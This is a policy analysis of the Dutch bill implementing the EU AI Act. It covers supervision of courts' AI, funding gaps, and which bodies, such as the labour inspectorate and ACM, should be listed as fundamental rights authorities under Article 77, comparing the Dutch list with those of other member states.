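### Judges as supervisors of judges' AI

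Two of the four judicial office-holders and boards on the list would also supervise AI. The procurator general would supervise high-risk AI in the ordinary courts, the Supreme Court, the Centrale Raad van Beroep and the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, and the chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would supervise it in that division. Under the Act, market surveillance must not affect judicial independence.

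The result is a degree of self-supervision. The chair would oversee the AI of the court he or she leads, and the procurator general would oversee his or her own office's AI. If either wanted documents for a data protection inquiry, the same person would make the request and answer it. The boards of the other two courts would have to ask the procurator general, even for an inquiry into a system their own court used.

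These supervisors would also have fewer powers. Article 2.5 of the bill exempts them from all of Chapter 3, which contains the fines and enforcement orders, and from several EU rules on corrective measures and mutual assistance between countries. They would keep the right under the AI Act to obtain a provider's documentation. For example, if the College asked about a tool that helps judges research case law, the procurator general could request the technical file but could not fine a software company that refused to supply it.

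The Raad voor de rechtspraak, the judiciary's advisory body, raised this problem in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). It asked the government to explain how enforcement could be effective and dissuasive without the usual instruments, especially for banned practices. It had no serious objections to the bill as a whole.

The Raad's main concern was the boundary between the AP and the procurator general. The bill seems to limit the procurator general to high-risk systems and to leave banned practices and transparency in the courts to the AP. The Raad wanted the procurator general to supervise any AI that could influence judicial work. Its example was software that assigns cases to judges. The Commission's draft guidelines do not treat such software as high-risk, although it affects how courts organise their judicial work.

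The Raad also pointed to a possible role for the AI Office. The exception for the administration of justice covers only high-risk systems. If the judiciary adapted a general-purpose model and built its own system on it, the AI Office might supervise courts' uses of AI that are not high-risk. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, would then be more closely involved in judges' work than the Dutch bill allows the AP to be for high-risk systems.

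Judicial independence justifies keeping the AP away from the courts' decisions. It is a less convincing reason to spare commercial suppliers from fines, since fining a company for withholding its test results need not involve the content of any case. The government could keep the judicial supervisors and still give them, or another authority, the power to penalise suppliers.

### The bill, the responses and the money

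The bill almost certainly has not become law as of December 2026. The six-week consultation ended at the beginning of June. In a note, the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned to put the revised bill before the council of ministers around the summer and then send it to the Council of State for advice. The Raad's advice, dated 15 July, is the latest known step. The cabinet will submit the bill to the lower house only once it has found all the money.

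In March the AP pressed for speed and said it was concerned about the lack of progress in setting up supervision, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). In April its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, welcomed the bill, as Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* reports. The cabinet largely followed the RDI and AP's joint advice, so the RDI probably supports the main design. The College's view of the draft is less clear. The bill leaves most of the division of labour to protocols and does not provide the structural funding that the College wanted.

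The AFM considers its own part of the bill workable, but disputes the division of tasks with DNB. It argues that both should supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, with the AFM focusing on consumers and DNB on financial stability. The dispute matters to the College because, under the current draft, a question about discrimination in a bank's credit model would probably go to DNB, although the AFM has more experience with the treatment of individual customers.

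The AFM is the only one of these authorities with a known staffing figure. Its budget framework for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts for the AI Act. The AFM expects to supervise about 6,600 companies that it licenses itself and about 340 that DNB licenses, though not all of them use AI that the Act covers. After trial investigations, it concluded that four posts would not be enough from 2027.

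In April, the cabinet was still working out the costs for the other market surveillance authorities. It mentioned two options, extra money and changing priorities within existing budgets. Members of the PRO party feared that changing priorities would force the AP to choose between its tasks, since the AP says it already has too little money. The funding passage in the cabinet's letter covers only the market surveillance authorities and contains no commitment to fund the College.

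A weakness in the plan is that the duties to cooperate will work only if both the AP and the College have the staff to carry them out. If only the AP had enough staff, it could send incident reports and requests for advice that the College had no time to study. If the AP was short of staff, the College would have to wait for the documents it requested.

### What a request can achieve before the bill takes effect

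According to the cabinet, the market surveillance authorities will have their formal task and powers only once the bill is in force. The AFM likewise writes that it cannot supervise until the government has designated it. So if the College sent the AP a request today about a recruitment tool, the AP could reply with whatever it was free to share, but it could not use the AI Act to demand the technical file from the provider. The College also could not require the AP to organise a technical test.

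The Netherlands has yet to appoint an authority that it was due to appoint by 2 August 2025. The Omnibus made this delay more harmful, because access now depends on that authority.

There are two partial exceptions. The AI Office does not need a Dutch law, so the College can already send it requests about the systems the AI Office supervises. The Act also indicates which existing supervisors are responsible for regulated products and financial institutions, so the College could argue that they must already cooperate with it. The AFM's position suggests, however, that they would refuse to use powers they have not formally received.

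For now the practical loss is small, because most of the records are not required until December 2027, and the College and the AP still have their own powers. The bans are a more urgent problem, because they have applied since February 2025 and no Dutch authority can yet fine a company under the AI Act for breaking them.

If the bill is still not in force in December 2027, the delay will start to affect individual cases. The College could then ask for a technical file that the provider must keep, but no Dutch authority would have the power to obtain it. Even without the bill, the authorities could prepare now by agreeing on contact persons, a standard request form and a deadline for replies.

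## Which other bodies should be on the list

The College and the AP can cite their place on an official list when they request documents about an AI system. The list does not include the labour inspectorate, the consumer authority ACM, the education inspectorate or the Nationale ombudsman, although all four deal with people whom such systems may harm. Whether they belong on it depends mainly on the phrase "obligations under Union law protecting fundamental rights" in Article 77(1).

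### Two readings of the test

On the narrow reading, a body qualifies only if it has a supervisory task under EU law and the purpose of that law is to protect fundamental rights. The cabinet used roughly this test. In a November 2024 letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2024) wrote that the list was for supervisors that already had a task under EU law in protecting fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and data protection. On the wide reading, a body also qualifies if it protects an interest that the EU Charter covers, such as working conditions, consumer protection, children's rights or voting, even under ordinary labour, consumer or media law.

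The best argument for the narrow reading is that the wide one excludes almost nobody. The Charter also covers property, the freedom to run a business and the environment, so nearly every regulator protects something in it. The AI Act's examples, in Recital 157, are equality bodies and data protection authorities. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler suggest that the Council added the reference to non-discrimination because EU directives gave equality bodies few powers. If so, they write, the article seems to cover only bodies with a basis in EU law. The Omnibus gives this reading some new support, because its Recital 36 refers to Union law "intended to protect fundamental rights", which sounds like a test of purpose.

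Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler nevertheless think the wide reading fits the AI Act better, because the Act aims for a high level of protection for all Charter rights. National duties to protect fundamental rights come largely from the Charter itself, so it should not matter whether a specific EU law provides for the body. Their example is consumer authorities, which member states set up under their own law although Article 38 of the Charter covers consumer protection.

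The wide reading also creates little extra work. A listed body has to cooperate and exchange information with the market surveillance authorities, but its mandate stays the same, and it can see documents only if it needs them for its existing work. A body that never deals with AI would have little to exchange and would never request documents.

A middle course would be to ask whether the EU law a body enforces gives concrete form to a particular Charter right. Rules on maximum working hours would pass this test, but rules on the accuracy of petrol pumps would not.

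The Dutch list does not follow the narrow reading consistently either. The *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* includes the College to cover fundamental rights "in the broad sense". EU directives provide for its work on equal treatment, but its wider human rights work is based on a Dutch statute and the Paris Principles, the UN's standards for national human rights institutions. If a mandate under Dutch law is enough for that part of the College's work, the cabinet needs another reason to leave out the Nationale ombudsman.

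### What the Dutch supervisors advised

*3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the final advice from the supervisors Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), recommended listing "in any case" the College and the AP. It placed the labour inspectorate, the education inspectorate and ACM among the sector supervisors, which would deal with AI under their existing powers. The AP and RDI wanted extra money for these bodies, and wanted national law to let them share information because the AI Act offers little basis for it.

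A short list may also protect more people than it appears to. The supervisors pointed out that EU law now covers almost all processing of personal data, so the AP can already act when such processing violates any Charter right, including the rights of children. The College covers the whole Charter. But neither body has inspectors who regularly visit warehouses or schools.

None of the four candidates appears to have asked publicly for a place on the list. The council of Dutch inspectorates approved the advice on 8 October 2024, and a joint committee of the digital regulators, which include ACM, approved it on 17 October. These approvals suggest that the two inspectorates and ACM accepted their role as sector supervisors. However, they were approving a whole system of supervision, and the words "in any case" left room for additions.

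The supervisors also could not use the Commission's interpretative note on Article 77, because it reached the member states only in late September. Bertuzzi (2024) reported on the note in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors' role under EU's AI Act*. It would be the obvious place to look for the Commission's view of who qualifies, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

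### Lists in other member states

According to the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2025), 25 member states had named 210 authorities by 2 May 2025, an average of just over eight each. The Dutch list of six is slightly shorter than average. Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) records only four for Greece.

Austria reads Article 77 most broadly. The government's official page, Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, lists fields including consumer, child and employee protection, media supervision, elections and ombudsman offices. According to the page, a body's powers must come from national legislation. The Dutch cabinet instead looked for a task under Union law. Organisations that think they qualify in Austria can apply by email, giving their legal basis.

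PrivacyEngine's *AI Act Authority Tracker*, compiled by a compliance company in July 2025, has 19 Austrian entries. They include the Chambers of Labour, which represent employees, and the regulators for energy, post and rail passengers. The regulators are presumably listed because they enforce consumer rules in their sectors. Austria limits the effect of such a long list by restricting each body to its own field, so a consumer authority cannot use Article 77 to investigate working conditions.

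Ireland has nine bodies on its list, including the electoral commission, the media regulator, the environment agency and four ombudsmen, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*. The department reads fundamental rights as including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, which also appear in Article 1 of the AI Act. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens counts the same three among the interests that the Act protects. Ireland did not list a labour inspectorate or a general consumer authority.

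Portugal's official *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights* has 14 entries, including the labour and education inspectorates, the energy regulator and the criminal investigation police, who may well use high-risk AI themselves. Despite its length, the list omits the data protection authority and the national ombudsman, which is also Portugal's human rights institution. Leaving out the data protection authority is hard to defend on either reading.

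A Commission spokesperson told Kroet in May 2025 that the Commission was working with member states towards a consistent understanding of which bodies to designate. At the time, Slovakia had named two bodies and Spain 22. The Commission could publish its interpretative note or challenge a list that is clearly too short, but it is not known to have done either.

### Four Dutch candidates

| Body | Main EU law it enforces | What it can do | Legal case for listing |
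|---|---|---|---|
| Labour inspectorate | Health and safety at work, working time | Inspect and fine | Strong |
| ACM | Consumer law, Digital Services Act | Investigate and fine | Strong for the Digital Services Act, weaker for consumer law |
| Nationale ombudsman | Very little | Investigate and recommend | Weak |
| Education inspectorate | Very little | Inspect schools and report on them | Weak |

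**The labour inspectorate** has the best claim to a place on the list. It enforces Dutch laws that implement EU directives on safe work and limits on working hours, and Article 31 of the Charter gives workers a right to both. In *CCOO* (2019), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the Working Time Directive in the light of that article, so the inspectorate enforces EU rules that give concrete form to a Charter right.

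Annex III covers software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitors their performance. If such software left warehouse staff too little time to rest, the Labour Inspectorate could already demand the rosters from the employer. Being on the list would help it obtain the provider's technical file and ask for a test of the software. It would gain less in cases of recruitment discrimination, because in March 2024 the Senate rejected a bill that would have let it supervise how employers prevent such discrimination.

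**ACM** has two possible grounds. The first is consumer law, which Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler use as their example. They concede that EU consumer law, unlike data protection law, does not require a dedicated authority. Another difficulty is that Article 38 requires the Union to pursue a high level of consumer protection in its policies, which is not quite the same as giving each consumer a right.

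The second ground is the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which ACM has enforced in the Netherlands since February 2025. One of the law's stated aims is to protect Charter rights online, so ACM could qualify even on the narrow reading. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler also consider digital services and media regulators potentially relevant. ACM already has strong powers to demand information from companies under its jurisdiction, so it would gain mainly from access to the documents of software suppliers outside it and from hearing about incidents.

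**The Nationale ombudsman** has a weaker legal claim to a place on the list but a greater practical need for one. The ombudsman investigates whether public authorities have treated people properly, a standard set by Dutch law, and cannot impose a decision. The more serious objection to including the office is that it has no mandate under EU law. Its lack of binding powers should not count against it, because the College's opinions are not binding either.

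The ombudsman might qualify even on the narrow reading, but only for its work under the EU's Screening Regulation. Since June 2026, that regulation has required national ombudsmen to take part in monitoring fundamental rights when authorities screen migrants.

Listing the ombudsman would also help fill a gap in the present list, since the College has only limited power to investigate discrimination by government. If a municipality used AI to select benefit recipients for checks, the ombudsman could investigate how it treated them and could already ask for its records. But the municipality may not know how the supplier tested the system, and listing would give the ombudsman a way to find out.

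**The education inspectorate** has the weakest case for inclusion under the Dutch test. It supervises Dutch education law, and the EU treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schools to the member states. The Charter includes a right to education, but the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law.

A subtler argument for listing the inspectorate is that the AI Act regulates software that assesses pupils or detects cheating, so a public school that uses it may be acting within the scope of EU law, and the Charter would then apply. But if that were enough, every supervisor in an Annex III field would become a fundamental rights authority, and the condition in Article 77 would mean very little. The inspectorate would meet Austria's test more easily, and Portugal has listed its counterpart. The inspectorate would learn from a technical file, for example,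 whether an assessment tool had been tested on pupils with dyslexia, which a school may not know.

### Whether the 2026 wording widens the class

The 2024 text covered bodies that supervised fundamental rights law "in relation to the use of" Annex III systems, so a body that worked mainly on other kinds of AI could be excluded. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union removed that phrase in July 2026, and a body no longer needs a connection with Annex III.

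The change helps ACM most, because its work under the Digital Services Act concerns systems such as recommendation algorithms, most of which are not high-risk. It also helps the Commissariaat voor de Media, the Dutch media regulator, which enforces rules based on an EU directive that require video platforms to protect minors and act against incitement to hatred. The change does little for the ombudsman or the education inspectorate, whose difficulty is the link with EU law.

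The practical gain may be modest even for ACM. The AI Act requires few records for AI that is not high-risk, so there will often be little to request. The right to ask for a technical test still covers only high-risk systems.

Recital 36 states that it is necessary to clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77, but the new article neither lists the relevant EU laws nor defines what kind of law counts. The legislature changed the scope of the class without settling the dispute over the two readings.

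### What an unlisted body can do

A body that meets the description in Article 77(1) legally has the power whether or not it is on the list. That provision does not mention the list, and the AI Act's rules on reporting incidents to fundamental rights authorities and consulting them refer to the same description. Article 1.1 of the Dutch bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, likewise defines a fundamental rights authority by reference to Article 77, not to the published list.

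In practice, an unlisted body would have to persuade the market surveillance authority that it qualifies. Suppose the labour inspectorate asked the AP for the technical file of a scheduling tool. If the AP wrongly agreed, it might disclose trade secrets unlawfully, while a wrong refusal would delay the inspectorate but carry little risk for the AP. A cautious AP would therefore tell the inspectorate to get listed first. It would also be unlikely to send incident reports to a body it did not regard as a fundamental rights authority.

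The inspectorate is part of a ministry, so it is unlikely to take the AP to court. A company is more likely to sue, arguing that the AP may not share its file with a body that does not qualify. Being on the list would help the inspectorate in that case but would not decide it, because a government cannot use the list to give a body powers that Article 77(1) does not give it.

Article 5.2 of the bill would offer some unlisted supervisors a weaker alternative, if the minister designated them. The market surveillance authority may share information it already holds but does not have to, and the article gives the other supervisor no right to a test. The labour inspectorate, ACM and the education inspectorate could use this route because they supervise compliance with legal rules. The ombudsman probably could not, because the office assesses whether an authority behaved properly. If the cabinet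 does not want to list the ombudsman, it should at least add the office to Article 5.2.

### The cabinet's further inquiry

In November 2024, the cabinet announced its further inquiry and promised to consider which bodies should be on the list when it decided how to organise AI supervision. It set out that decision in April 2026, when the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) named the same six bodies "for the time being".

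The cabinet does not appear to have published a result of the inquiry, the names of the bodies it considered or its reasons for leaving any of them out. It may have found no other body that qualified, or it may never have finished the inquiry, and the words "for the time being" fit either explanation.

The interior and justice ministries could clear up much of this by publishing their 2024 inventory, along with the EU laws they counted as protecting fundamental rights. That should show how they decided which bodies to include. The ministries also have a new reason to review the list, because the definition changed in July 2026 and Article 77(2) requires member states to keep their lists up to date. The labour inspectorate and ACM would be the sensible places to start.
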